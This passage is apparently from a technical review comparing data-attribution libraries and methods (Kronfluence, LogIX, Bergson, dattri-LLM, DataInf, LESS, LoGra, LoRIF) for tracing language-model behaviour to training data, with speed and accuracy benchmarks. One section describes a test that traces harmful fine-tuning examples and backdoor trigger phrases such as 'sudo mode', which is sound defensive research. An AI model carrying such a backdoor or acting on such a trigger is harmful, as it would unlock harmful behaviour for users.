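For the 1,000-by-4,000 layer, the threshold is 800 tokens. The full matrix takes 4 million numbers whatever the passage length, while the factors take 2.56 million for a 512-token passage and 10.24 million for a 2,048-token passage. The threshold is higher for larger layers. In a 7-billion-parameter model from Qwen, a family of models with public weights, the widest layers are 3,584 by 18,944 and the threshold is about 3,000 tokens.

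If a library compresses both vectors to 64 numbers each, the threshold falls to 32 tokens, and the full matrix is smaller than the factors for any longer sequence. For 512 tokens, the full matrix has 4,096 entries, while the factors have 65,536.

Computation has its own threshold. A library can take the dot product of two gradients without ever building the matrices:

$$\langle \nabla_W L^{(i)},\nabla_W L^{(j)}\rangle=\sum_{t}\sum_{s}\bigl(a_t^{(i)}\cdot a_s^{(j)}\bigr)\bigl(g_t^{(i)}\cdot g_s^{(j)}\bigr)$$

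Comparing two passages using factors means comparing every token of one with every token of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Building full matrices takes more work at the start, but each comparison after that takes little computation. By the operation counts in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), comparing one 512-token passage with another in the example layer takes about 1.3 billion operations with factors and 4.1 billion with full matrices. Comparing 32 passages with 32 others takes about 1.3 trillion with factors and 135 billion with matrices, because the library builds each matrix once and uses it 32 times.

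dattri-LLM estimates both costs for each layer and each operation, and picks the cheaper one. Liu and colleagues tested this on Pythia-410M, a small open model, with one query and passages of 32 to 2,048 tokens. The automatic choice was never more than about 2.8 percent slower than the better of the two fixed choices. Always building full matrices took 16 to 50 percent longer for passages of up to 512 tokens, and always keeping factors took about 17 percent longer at 2,048. The savings are modest for time, but at 32 tokens the full matrices also raised peak memory to 4.8 times as much.

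### Kronfluence, simple-influence and LogIX

The Toronto group had published attribution code before the Anthropic study. The torch-influence library is the code for the 2022 paper on the PBRF, according to its page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Bae then wrote simple-influence, a small library meant to be easy to read and adapt. The *Simple Influence* README, on Bae's GitHub account (pomonam), dates the first version to 14 October 2023, two months after the Anthropic study. The library offers EK-FAC influence functions and several baselines, with worked examples up to GPT-2, but it runs on a single GPU.

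Kronfluence is Bae's library for heavier use. According to its Ecosyste.ms page, the repository dates from March 2024 and has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the code, including commercially. Kronfluence computes K-FAC and EK-FAC influences, scores whole passages or single tokens, and supports DDP and FSDP. It handles only linear and convolutional layers, but the linear layers contain most of a language model's weights.

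Kronfluence compresses query gradients, as the 2023 study did, but it doesn't store training gradients for later queries, so a user with a new query has to go through the training data again. In the README, Bae gives Llama-3-8B as an example of a model Kronfluence can handle and recommends LogIX for larger models or many queries.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon wrote LogIX alongside their projection method, LoGra, and they too chose the Apache 2.0 licence. The LogIX repository is older than Kronfluence's; Ecosyste.ms' *LogIX* page dates it to September 2023. Choe and colleagues designed it for people who already have working training code. The user adds a few lines around the training loop, and LogIX records compressed gradients to disk in the order it will later read them. It writes one batch while the GPU works on the next, and likewise loads stored gradients while the GPU is working.

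The speed test in the LogIX paper used Llama3-8B-Instruct, a billion tokens of web text and one A100 GPU. EK-FAC, which recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries, scored about 12 pairs of training passage and query per second. LogIX scored about 79,000, which the paper reports as a 6,500-fold improvement.

Much of that gain comes from comparing batches of 4 queries for EK-FAC with batches of 256 for LogIX. With 4 queries each, LogIX was about 130 times as fast. The reported gain also leaves out the first pass, which fills the store. That pass would take about 59 hours at the reported speed and use about 3.5 terabytes of disk. With it included, 256 queries would take about 61 hours with LogIX and 11,300 with EK-FAC, so LogIX would be roughly 185 times as fast for the first batch. The gain would grow with every further batch. At the prices Choe and colleagues quote, the disk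 would cost about 10 cents an hour, compared with 4 dollars for the GPU.

LogIX has only one built-in attribution method, influence functions, though its developers offer in the README to add others on request. It is unclear how large a model LogIX can handle. The README lists support for FSDP, which splits a model across GPUs, but Liu and colleagues report that the current version can't do this. In their tests it stopped at 32 billion parameters.

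### dattri and Bergson

The Illinois group's *dattri* has the widest selection of methods. It offers several ways of inverting the Hessian, including EK-FAC and the LiSSA solver, as well as TracIn, TRAK, DataInf and Shapley-value methods. Its ready-made benchmarks include models trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and piano music, and a tiny language model trained on Shakespeare.

dattri's weakness is scale, since it can't divide a model across GPUs. When EleutherAI tried it on a machine with eight A100s, the largest models on which it finished had 1.5 billion parameters for the plain gradient dot product and 0.77 billion for EK-FAC, which needed a patch to run on text. These sizes are large enough to compare methods by retraining, since few groups have the compute to retrain anything bigger hundreds of times.

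EleutherAI began Bergson as Quelle in May 2025 and released it under the permissive MIT licence. According to the README that Ecosyste.ms stored in spring 2026, the project first focused on TrackStar, Google's method for large corpora. The developers added EK-FAC in January 2026 and MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, in March. The paper, *Bergson* by Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), followed in June.

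Bergson can either store gradients or score queries in a single pass. It supports LoRA adapters, scores individual tokens, and can trace behaviour that a judge has rated, even when there is no correct text to compute a loss on. It doesn't include LoGra, DataInf or the iterative solvers. It also can't track the separate experts in some recent mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network.

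Quirke and colleagues describe Bergson as the first open-source implementation of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. This seems to be wrong for SOURCE, because Bae's version log for simple-influence records its addition in June 2024, two years earlier. The entry gives only a month, and Bae could have edited the log at any time, so the commit history would be better evidence. Bergson probably didn't include SOURCE until shortly before the paper, since a mid-May 2026 copy of EleutherAI's *Bergson* README lists EK-FAC, TrackStar and MAGIC but not SOURCE. In their conclusion, Quirke and colleagues make the narrower claim that Bergson is the first scalable open implementation of unrolled differentiation. Simple-influence doesn't contradict that, because it runs on only one GPU.

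In one of the Bergson paper's two scaling tests, Quirke and colleagues timed MAGIC, EK-FAC, TrackStar and gradient cosine similarity as they increased the amount of training data a thousandfold. They attributed a single query on one 80-gigabyte A100, using Pythia-160M and 512-token passages, and compared the results with the time needed to train the model on the same number of tokens. According to Bergson's documentation, MAGIC takes the equivalent of three to five training runs, while EK-FAC and TrackStar take about one or two. This is practical after fine-tuning, but even one more pretraining run is expensive.

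In the other test, they collected gradients for 10 million tokens on 1 to 16 A100s, using Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. They compared the times with an ideal in which doubling the number of GPUs halves the run time, apart from a fixed start-up time. They put a full copy of each smaller model on every GPU and split the largest model across the GPUs within each machine. The results appear only as curves, and the test leaves out fitting the Hessian, which is harder to scale.

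Numerical precision can matter as much as the number of GPUs. Some models give different gradients for the same passage depending on which other passages are in its batch, and Bergson includes a check for this. Higher precision can fix the problem, but it can be much slower. With OLMo-2-1B, a fully open model, EleutherAI processed 500 documents in 45.5 seconds at 16-bit precision and 131.8 seconds at full 32-bit precision. An intermediate setting took 51.3 seconds, and the developers think it may be accurate enough for many models.

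### dattri-LLM and its benchmark

The Illinois group and a colleague at Google presented dattri-LLM in September 2026. The library uses basic tools from dattri but is designed for much larger models. A user can wrap an existing training run in one command, without changing the training code, and the library captures gradients during training. It offers TracIn, K-FAC, EK-FAC and some methods that follow the training run, but Liu and colleagues don't list SOURCE or MAGIC among its built-in methods. They give an address for the source code and promise an official release once a conference or journal accepts the paper.

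The library can also act on the gradients during training, for example by dropping the least useful half of each batch. Dropping half of each batch this way on Llama-3.2-1B raised the time per training step from 89 to 146 milliseconds, compared with 154 milliseconds for a program built specifically for the task.

In their main speed test, Liu and colleagues ran dattri-LLM, LogIX, Bergson and Kronfluence on three tasks: the plain gradient dot product, K-FAC and EK-FAC. They used eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, 512-token passages from WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles) and four H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Each library used the largest batch it could complete. They timed the whole attribution, including fitting the Hessian, but not loading the model.

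On average, dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest other library in each configuration. For the gradient dot product, it was 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast as Kronfluence and 1.4 to 8.9 times as fast as Bergson, and the difference from Bergson was smallest on the largest models. For K-FAC and EK-FAC, it was on average 3.8 times as fast as LogIX.

On EK-FAC, dattri-LLM had a far larger lead over the other two libraries, running roughly 40 to 120 times as fast as Kronfluence and 100 to 170 times as fast as Bergson. These comparisons are unequal because dattri-LLM compressed each layer's inputs and output gradients to 64 numbers each, while Kronfluence and Bergson fitted the full curvature factors. For the 1,000-by-4,000 layer, the compressed factors have about 8,000 entries, and the full ones have 17 million. The 3.2-fold average is less affected because the fastest other library on K-FAC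 and EK-FAC was always LogIX, which used the same compression.

The workload was also very small. Each run scored 512 passages, about 260,000 tokens, against one query, or four queries for the two largest models. On the smallest model, Bergson took around three minutes to run EK-FAC, while dattri-LLM took about 1.5 seconds. Bergson probably spent much of that time decomposing its large curvature matrices. It has to do this only once, however much data it scores, so the time would matter much less on a corpus of millions of passages.

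Liu and colleagues had an obvious interest in the result, as they were testing their own library. To their credit, they also ran a more equal comparison, with Pythia-410M on one A40 GPU, 1,024 passages and a batch size of 8 for every library. These are some of the times and peak memory figures:

| Task | dattri-LLM | Bergson | Kronfluence | LogIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, uncompressed, 1 query | 45 s, 11 GB | 53 s, 13 GB | 50 s, 11 GB | out of memory |
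| EK-FAC, uncompressed, 1 query | 223 s, 21 GB | 278 s, 27 GB | 347 s, 15 GB | out of memory |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed, 16 queries | 230 s, 38 GB | 461 s, 44 GB | 360 s, 28 GB | out of memory |
| EK-FAC, compressed, 1 query | 58 s, 10 GB | not supported | not supported | 143 s, 7 GB |

dattri-LLM still won every test that involved curvature, but by much less. With uncompressed K-FAC and EK-FAC, it was 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast as Bergson and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as Kronfluence. On the gradient dot product, it was roughly level with both, except that Bergson took about twice as long on 16 uncompressed queries.

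dattri-LLM did not always use the least memory. Kronfluence used less for uncompressed EK-FAC. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a batch size of one, LogIX needed 70 gigabytes for EK-FAC, while dattri-LLM needed 122.

More queries can widen the gap again. On one B200 GPU, Liu and colleagues scored 64 queries against 512 short passages from the fine-tuning data of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Uncompressed EK-FAC took 447 seconds in dattri-LLM and 4,560 in Bergson. They processed the queries in the largest groups that would fit in memory, so a library with less free memory has to go through the training gradients more often.

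The same test shows that methods that track the training process still need a lot of time, disk space or GPU memory. Bergson's version of SOURCE took nearly eight hours on the Qwen model and exceeded the one-terabyte disk limit on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. MAGIC ran out of GPU memory on both models, although it had worked on GPT-2. These results don't measure accuracy, and a fast library is of little use if its compression removes the effect the user is looking for.

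Both EleutherAI and the Illinois group also looked for the largest model that each library could handle. Their answers don't match:

| Library | Dot product, 8 A100s (Quirke and colleagues) | EK-FAC, 8 A100s (Quirke and colleagues) | Dot product, 4 H200s (Liu and colleagues) | EK-FAC, 4 H200s (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronfluence | 32B | 14B | 7B | 3B |
| LogIX | not tested | not tested | 32B | 32B |
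| dattri | 1.5B | 0.77B | not tested | not tested |
| Bergson | 72B | 14B | 110B | 7B |
| dattri-LLM | not tested | not tested | 110B | 110B |

Hardware can't explain all of this. Eight 80-gigabyte A100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, only slightly more than the 564 of four H200s, yet Kronfluence handled a model more than four times as large in EleutherAI's test. Quirke and colleagues replaced Kronfluence's tool for splitting models, which failed on models with frozen parameters, and that may account for some of the difference. Setting up another group's library well is hard, so each group's figures for its own software are more reliable than its figures for a rival's.

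The software also changes quickly. Liu and colleagues used Bergson 0.26.1 in their accuracy tests. By 21 October 2026, EleutherAI had released version 2.4.0, which it advertised on the Python Package Index as able to run across several machines on models with more than 70 billion parameters. Anyone choosing a library would do well to time it on their own model and data, and Bergson's developers make this easier by publishing their benchmark scripts.

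### How much people use the libraries

The best evidence that a library is used is research by people outside its development team, and Bergson has at least one clear example. HCAI Lab's *Capabilibara* project, which traces language models' capabilities to regions of their training data, used Bergson's TrackStar code to score documents from Dolma 3 for OLMo3-7B. The group published the scores for each document. Quirke and colleagues also point to a study of emergent misalignment, but four of its five authors helped write Bergson.

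Developers of other libraries have benchmarked Kronfluence and LogIX against their own packages. This shows that both work for people who didn't write them, though not that anyone relies on them to answer a question about a model. In the Kronfluence README, Bae thanks nine people for feedback, including Laura Ruis, Lev McKinney and five of the researchers behind LogIX. The early audience seems to have been mostly people the Toronto group already knew. The clearest example of dattri's reuse is dattri-LLM, which comes from the same laboratory and is too new to have much of a record.

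In January 2026, Bergson maintainer luciaquirke (2026) merged benchmark code despite calling its state "subpar", partly because people were asking how long runs would take. So Bergson had users by then, although the comment doesn't indicate how many.

Stars on GitHub, which hosts all of these projects, are easier to count but harder to interpret. Ecosyste.ms recorded 40 for LogIX in May 2024, 80 for Kronfluence in July 2024 and 25 for Bergson in September 2025. These dates are too far apart to rank the libraries, and Bergson has since added most of its methods. A star is a bookmark, and many people who star a project never install it. The Linux Foundation, which also tracks these figures, cautions on its page for an unrelated project, *Coq*, that star and fork counts can be artificially high. Download counts can also mislead, because automated tests often reinstall a package every time a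 developer changes some code, so one busy project can look like hundreds of users.

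## Cheaper estimates through gradient projection and LoRA adapters

A group without a large cluster can shrink the influence calculation by computing gradients only for the small matrices that LoRA trained in a fine-tuned model, or by computing gradients for the whole model and compressing each one before storing it. People often confuse the two approaches, partly because a popular compression method copies LoRA's layout and some methods do both.

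In models with 7 billion parameters, a weight matrix commonly has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for it has two matrices of 8 × 4,096 numbers each, or 65,536 in total, so each example's gradient has 256 times fewer entries. Ignoring the other weights loses nothing, because fine-tuning never changed them. However, the influence scores cover only the fine-tuning examples, since the pretraining data shaped the weights that LoRA left fixed.

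Compression reduces all 16.8 million entries to a few thousand. It also works for pretraining data, but it discards information, and the library still has to compute every example's gradient through the full model.

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) is a simple example of using LoRA to shrink the gradient. It puts rank-8 adapters on the attention layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which leaves about 1.2 million trainable parameters, or 0.12 percent of the model. The Hessian is still large, however. Even the single adapter above has a Hessian with 4.3 billion entries, which would take 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and a 7-billion-parameter model can easily have a hundred adapters.

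### DataInf: averaging inverses instead of inverting an average

*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids building that matrix by changing the order of two operations. It first replaces each layer's Hessian with the average of $g_ig_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of training example $i$. For a language model's usual loss, the two agree on average if the labels come from the model's own predictions. DataInf uses the real labels, so this step is already an approximation.

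The standard formula averages these matrices over the $n$ training examples, adds the damping $\lambda$ and inverts the result. DataInf inverts first and averages afterwards:

$$\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i} g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i}\bigl(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}$$

This helps because each matrix on the right is very simple. The Sherman-Morrison formula, a standard result in linear algebra, gives its inverse directly:

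$$\bigl(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\Bigl(I-\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+g_i^\top g_i}\Bigr)$$

Multiplying by the query gradient $v$ on one side and a training gradient $g_k$ on the other leaves only dot products. The layer's contribution to the influence of example $k$ is

$$-\frac1\lambda\Bigl(v^\top g_k-\frac1n\sum_{i}\frac{(v^\top g_i)(g_i^\top g_k)}{\lambda+g_i^\top g_i}\Bigr)$$

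The first term is the plain gradient dot product, and the sum corrects for curvature. No step needs an iterative solver or a matrix larger than a gradient.

The swap introduces an error. Suppose a layer has one parameter, two training examples have gradients 1 and 3, and the damping is 1. The average squared gradient is 5, so the true inverse is 1/(5 + 1), or 0.167. DataInf inverts 1 + 1 and 9 + 1 separately and averages the results, 0.5 and 0.1, to get 0.3, which is 80 percent too high.

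The error can change the ranking when there are many parameters, though with a single parameter it only rescales every score equally. DataInf always corrects too little for curvature, because it never gives a direction less weight than the exact inverse does. Relative to the plain dot product, the fractional cuts that DataInf makes to the weights of all the directions in a layer add up to less than 1, so it can cut at most one direction's weight by more than half, even in a layer with 65,536 directions. That may be enough if all the gradients share one dominant direction, but the exact inverse can suppress hundreds of directions.

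Kwon and colleagues prove that the error in a layer's inverse grows no faster than the square of the layer's parameter count, as long as the gradient entries and the damping stay bounded. The full 4,096-by-4,096 layer has 256 times as many parameters as its adapter, so its bound is about 65,000 times as large. This is their argument for pairing DataInf with LoRA. They acknowledge that the bound may be pessimistic. It is very loose, because with fixed damping the exact and approximate inverses both lie between 0 and $1/\lambda$ in every direction, so the error can't exceed $1/\lambda$ in a layer of any size.

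To test DataInf, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for them to solve the damped formula exactly, on four classification datasets in which they had flipped a fifth of the training labels. On a dataset of paraphrases, with rank-1 adapters, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones, compared with 0.50 for the plain dot product and 0.45 for the iterative solver LiSSA. DataInf's correlation generally fell as the rank rose from 1 to 4, and many people use rank 8 or higher. But DataInf was fast. On another of the datasets, it computed 4,500 scores in 13 seconds, while LiSSA took 70 seconds and the exact formula took just over three hours.

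Kwon and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on sets of 900 examples in ten classes and checked whether the top-ranked training examples came from the same class as the query. For arithmetic word problems without written reasoning, 99.9 percent did with DataInf and 25.8 percent with the dot product. For sentence transformations, such as reversing word order, both methods scored above 98 percent. Sharing a class with the query is a plausible sign of influence, but they didn't retrain the model to check whether those examples had caused the answer.

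### LESS: choosing fine-tuning data

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) combine LoRA with gradient compression to choose which examples to include in a fine-tuning run. They first train LoRA adapters on a random 5 percent of the candidate data in a short warm-up run of four passes, saving a checkpoint after each pass. At every checkpoint, they compute each candidate's gradient for the adapters alone, which for Llama-2-7B is less than 2 percent of the size of the model. They then compress this gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection and store it. For a new task, they compute the same kind of gradient for a few example questions and look for candidates whose gradients point in a similar direction.

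The score of a candidate $z$ for a target example $z'$ is

$$\sum_{i}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\bigl(\nabla L(z',\theta_i),\;\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\bigr)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model after pass $i$, $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that pass, and $\Gamma$ is the step that the Adam optimizer would take on $z$. Developers nearly always fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient according to its recent size. The resulting step can point in a rather different direction from the gradient itself.

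An example's gradient is an average over its tokens, and averages over many tokens tend to be small, so a dot product favours short answers. Xia and colleagues found that this made the selected data markedly worse. Cosine similarity addresses this bias by ignoring the size of the gradients, but it also ignores any real difference in how much two examples would change the model.

LESS does not use a Hessian, and Xia and colleagues distinguish it from influence functions. It is closer to TracIn, Google's method of comparing gradients at saved checkpoints. They tested it on a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples and three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, question answering in several languages, and reasoning. Training on the top-scoring 5 percent often gave better results than training on the whole pool, and data selected using a small model could also be useful for a larger model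 or one from another family. Because they trained models on the selected data, this is more direct evidence than matching classes. But they tested thousands of examples together, so the results provide little evidence about whether LESS ranks any two of them correctly.

Computing all those gradients is slow even with LoRA. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small text encoder to predict LoRA-gradient rankings from the text alone. Once trained, the encoder scores examples about 35 times as fast as gradient methods run on the 4-billion-parameter target model. Its accuracy drops considerably on kinds of text it didn't see in training, so it suits people who will score a lot of similar data.

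### Poor results on LoRA-tuned models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues at Singapore Management University mostly answered no. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA and compared DataInf, LiSSA and the plain gradient dot product with representation similarity. This last method uses no gradients and finds training examples whose internal activations resemble the query's.

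In one test, the team mixed 20 harmful training examples with different numbers of harmless ones, then used each method to identify which examples had led the model to comply with a new harmful request. The harmful examples caused this compliance, at least as a group. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on them raised its compliance rate from 0.24 to 91 percent, while harmless examples alone left it below 1 percent.

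In another test, the right answer was any training example of the query's class, using five emotions, ten sentence transformations or ten kinds of arithmetic problem. The last test involved backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" that unlock harmful behaviour, and the methods had to find training examples with the same phrase. These are the percentages of Llama-2-7B queries for which the top-ranked example was of the expected kind:

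| Test | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, one phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
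| Backdoors, five phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

When harmful examples made up 8 percent of the data, DataInf found them about as well as random selection would have. Representation similarity did far better at the top of the list, but its lead could shrink further down. In the same test on Mistral, only 16 percent of the top results from representation similarity were harmful, compared with 10 or 11 percent for the gradient methods.

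Li, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned fresh models on the examples each method picked. On the emotion and sentence transformation tasks, models trained on data chosen by representation similarity did better, a result that is harder to dismiss than a mismatch of classes.

The sentence-transformation data came from the DataInf paper, which reported Kwon and colleagues' test of the method on Llama-2-13B. In that test, 99.7 percent of DataInf's top results had the right class, compared with 24.4 percent in the Singapore team's test on Llama-2-7B. The two groups used different models and fine-tuning runs, so DataInf's success evidently depends heavily on such details.

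The team offers three explanations for the failures. The most technical is that a LoRA-tuned model's Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, so adding damping and inverting gives something close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The influence formula then reduces to the gradient dot product. LiSSA and the dot product do have nearly identical results in the table.

But this argument doesn't work for an exact inverse. Suppose 10 directions out of 10,000 have a curvature of 1 and the rest have none. The average curvature is 0.001, and damping is commonly set to a tenth of the average, which is 0.0001 here. The exact inverse gives the ten curved directions a weight of about 1 and the others a weight of 10,000. If the curvature comes from the training gradients, as in DataInf's version of the formula, those gradients lie in the ten curved directions, so the identity matrix is a very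 poor substitute.

The argument does apply to the approximations the team tested. Kwon and colleagues had already found that LiSSA either failed to converge on large models or reduced to the dot product, and DataInf can strongly correct only one direction per layer. The Singapore study didn't include EK-FAC or LoGra, so it is much stronger evidence against LiSSA and DataInf than against influence functions in general.

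Another explanation is that nobody knows when fine-tuning has converged. The team found that the accuracy of the gradient methods varied erratically between checkpoints saved during training, while representation similarity stayed accurate. This is a practical problem because a user has to pick a checkpoint. However, convergence can't be essential, because Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that scores from models with no training on the target data still carried some information about the effects of retraining.

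Finally, Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which needn't match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13. The harmless data barely affected its compliance with harmful requests, while the harmful data raised compliance by 91 percentage points. But the influence formula multiplies the change in parameters by the query gradient instead of measuring its length, so two changes of equal length can have opposite effects on the query. A better objection would be that a linear approximation can't be expected to predict such an abrupt change in behaviour.

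Later results are more favourable to gradients, though not to DataInf. Kachler and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks from Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, using Pythia-1B. One task was to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 chat examples, in two versions of the pool. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Mixed pool | Uniform pool |
|---|---|---|
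| LESS | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Representation similarity | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| DataInf | 0.15 | 0.18 |

DataInf came last, behind a simple text search, and took more than three times as long as gradient similarity. It did much better on the other task, finding the training examples behind a made-up fact. The three gradient methods retrieved 47 to 50 percent of the right examples in their top 50, compared with 38 percent for representation similarity. But representation similarity was slightly better than LESS and DataInf at placing a correct example near the very top. Kachler and colleagues were building a tool that imitates LoRA gradients, so they had reason to hope those gradients would do well, but they didn't design the tasks.

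Two other lines of work bear on the objection. Ilyas and Engstrom applied MAGIC, which needs no Hessian, to a LoRA-tuned Gemma-2B. For pretraining, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found that top-ranked examples were relevant on average, though not always directly.

### LoGra: compressing a gradient without building it

Tracing a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data requires gradients for the full weights. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) uses EK-FAC to trace models whose fine-tuning changed every parameter. A library has to compress these gradients to store them for later queries.

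The usual way to shrink a gradient is random projection, which multiplies it by a matrix of random numbers with far fewer rows than columns. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, this roughly preserves the distances between vectors. But reducing a gradient from 8 billion entries to about 4,000 requires a 128-terabyte matrix. TRAK avoids storing the matrix, but it still ran out of memory on the models that Choe and colleagues tried.

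Their method, LoGra, takes advantage of the fact that a linear layer's gradient is a sum of products $g_ta_t^\top$, one for each token's output gradient $g_t$ and input $a_t$. It shrinks these two vectors separately, with one small matrix $P_i$ for the inputs and another, $P_o$, for the output gradients, and only then multiplies them together:

$$\sum_t (P_o\,g_t)(P_i\,a_t)^\top=P_o\Bigl(\sum_t g_t\,a_t^\top\Bigr)P_i^\top$$

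The right-hand side is a compressed version of the full gradient, and the left-hand side produces exactly the same numbers without building the full gradient. If both matrices reduce 4,096 numbers to 64, the result has 64 × 64, or 4,096, entries. The two matrices have about 524,000 entries in total, while a single matrix that projected the flattened gradient to the same size would have 69 billion. For the whole 8-billion-parameter model, LoGra's matrices take about 1 gigabyte. However, Liu and colleagues point out that projecting the whole gradient also works for layers whose gradients don't factor in this way.

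LoGra is implemented much like LoRA. Choe and colleagues attach a small side branch to each layer, consisting of $P_i$, a 64-by-64 matrix of zeros, and the transpose of $P_o$. Because of the zeros, the branch doesn't change the model's output. But the gradient for the zero matrix is exactly the compressed gradient, so ordinary training software can compute it. Unlike LoRA, which trains its thin matrices, LoGra only reads off the gradient.

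The compressed Hessian for the example layer has 4,096 rows and columns, small enough to compute from the stored gradients and invert directly. LoGra therefore doesn't need EK-FAC's assumption that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients.

Choe and colleagues also explain why discarding so much of the gradient might be acceptable. Damping already shrinks the contribution of directions with little curvature. With damping of 1, a direction with a curvature of 9 keeps 90 percent of its contribution, and one with a curvature of 0.1 keeps about 9 percent. A projection onto the high-curvature directions would drop the rest. LoGra can use K-FAC to find these directions and choose its matrices accordingly, or it can choose the matrices at random. Using K-FAC was more accurate on two image tasks but less accurate on GPT-2, so the team used random matrices for its large language models.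 The explanation is therefore weakest for those models, because random matrices don't favour high-curvature directions.

To test LoGra's accuracy, its developers retrained small models up to 1,800 times: two image classifiers, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. In one test, they removed the examples that each method ranked highest and measured how much the output changed. They also computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS). LoGra performed slightly worse than EK-FAC but much better than the gradient dot product, representation similarity and, on the image tasks, TRAK.

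Nobody could repeat that test on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the model on which LoGra ran 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC with a fifth of the GPU memory, so Choe and colleagues could only judge the results by reading them. For a response about a product for manipulating dreams, the top passage was a scientific article about inducing lucid dreams. Other matches made no apparent sense, especially for Pythia-1.4B. The team first had to adjust the scores because the raw formula kept returning odd passages with very large gradients. They also didn't know which documents Llama 3 had trained on, so they searched a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and assumed most of it was in the training data. A sensible match is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the model learned anything from the passage.

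### GraSS and LoRIF: faster compression and larger projections

Later work tried to reduce the time LoGra takes to compress each gradient and the space it takes to store the results. *GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) addressed the compression time. Its version for linear layers keeps a random selection of the entries in each input and output gradient, say 128 out of 4,096, and multiplies the selected entries together to make a small gradient with 128 × 128 entries. It then adds each of these entries, with a random sign, to one of 4,096 slots. This sparse random projection needs one addition per entry, where a dense projection would need thousands.

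On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the compression step alone processed about 73,000 tokens per second, compared with 27,000 for LoGra. Compression is only a small part of the work, so overall speed, including running the model and saving the results, rose by roughly 17 percent, from about 7,400 to 8,600 tokens per second.

On GPT-2, with 4,096 numbers per layer, GraSS was about as accurate as LoGra, with an LDS of 0.236 against 0.234. Surprisingly, the LDS was 0.239 when Hu and colleagues skipped the projection and kept 64 random entries from each side. They say the reason this works so well remains largely unexplored. With only 256 numbers per layer, random selection was less accurate than LoGra, with an LDS of 0.103 against 0.119.

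LoRIF, from January 2026, reduces the storage needed for compressed gradients. Larger projections improve accuracy, but LoGra's files grow with the number of entries in each compressed gradient, and its Hessians grow with the square of that number. Li, Le and colleagues noticed that a compressed gradient is often close to the product of one column and one row, so LoRIF stores only those two vectors. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, a 1,024-by-1,024 compressed gradient has over a million entries, but LoRIF stores it as 2,048 numbers, half as many as LoGra needs for a 64-by-64 one. The researchers found that, for a given amount of storage, enlarging the projection worked better than storing each gradient more accurately.

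LoRIF also simplifies the Hessian. It finds the few hundred or few thousand directions in which the training gradients are largest and weights each one by $1/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the curvature in that direction. All other directions get $1/\lambda$, as if they had no curvature. Unlike DataInf, LoRIF can strongly correct as many directions as the user has room to store.

Li, Le and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 with 487 queries. A gibibyte (GiB) is slightly more than a gigabyte:

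| Method | LDS | Storage | Time to answer the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, large | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 s |

EK-FAC is still clearly the most accurate method, so compression reduces accuracy even on a model with 124 million parameters. LoGra and the dot product used compressed gradients of the same size, so the difference in their accuracy comes from the Hessian. That difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Hessian doesn't matter in language models, although this GPT-2 model had no LoRA adapters.

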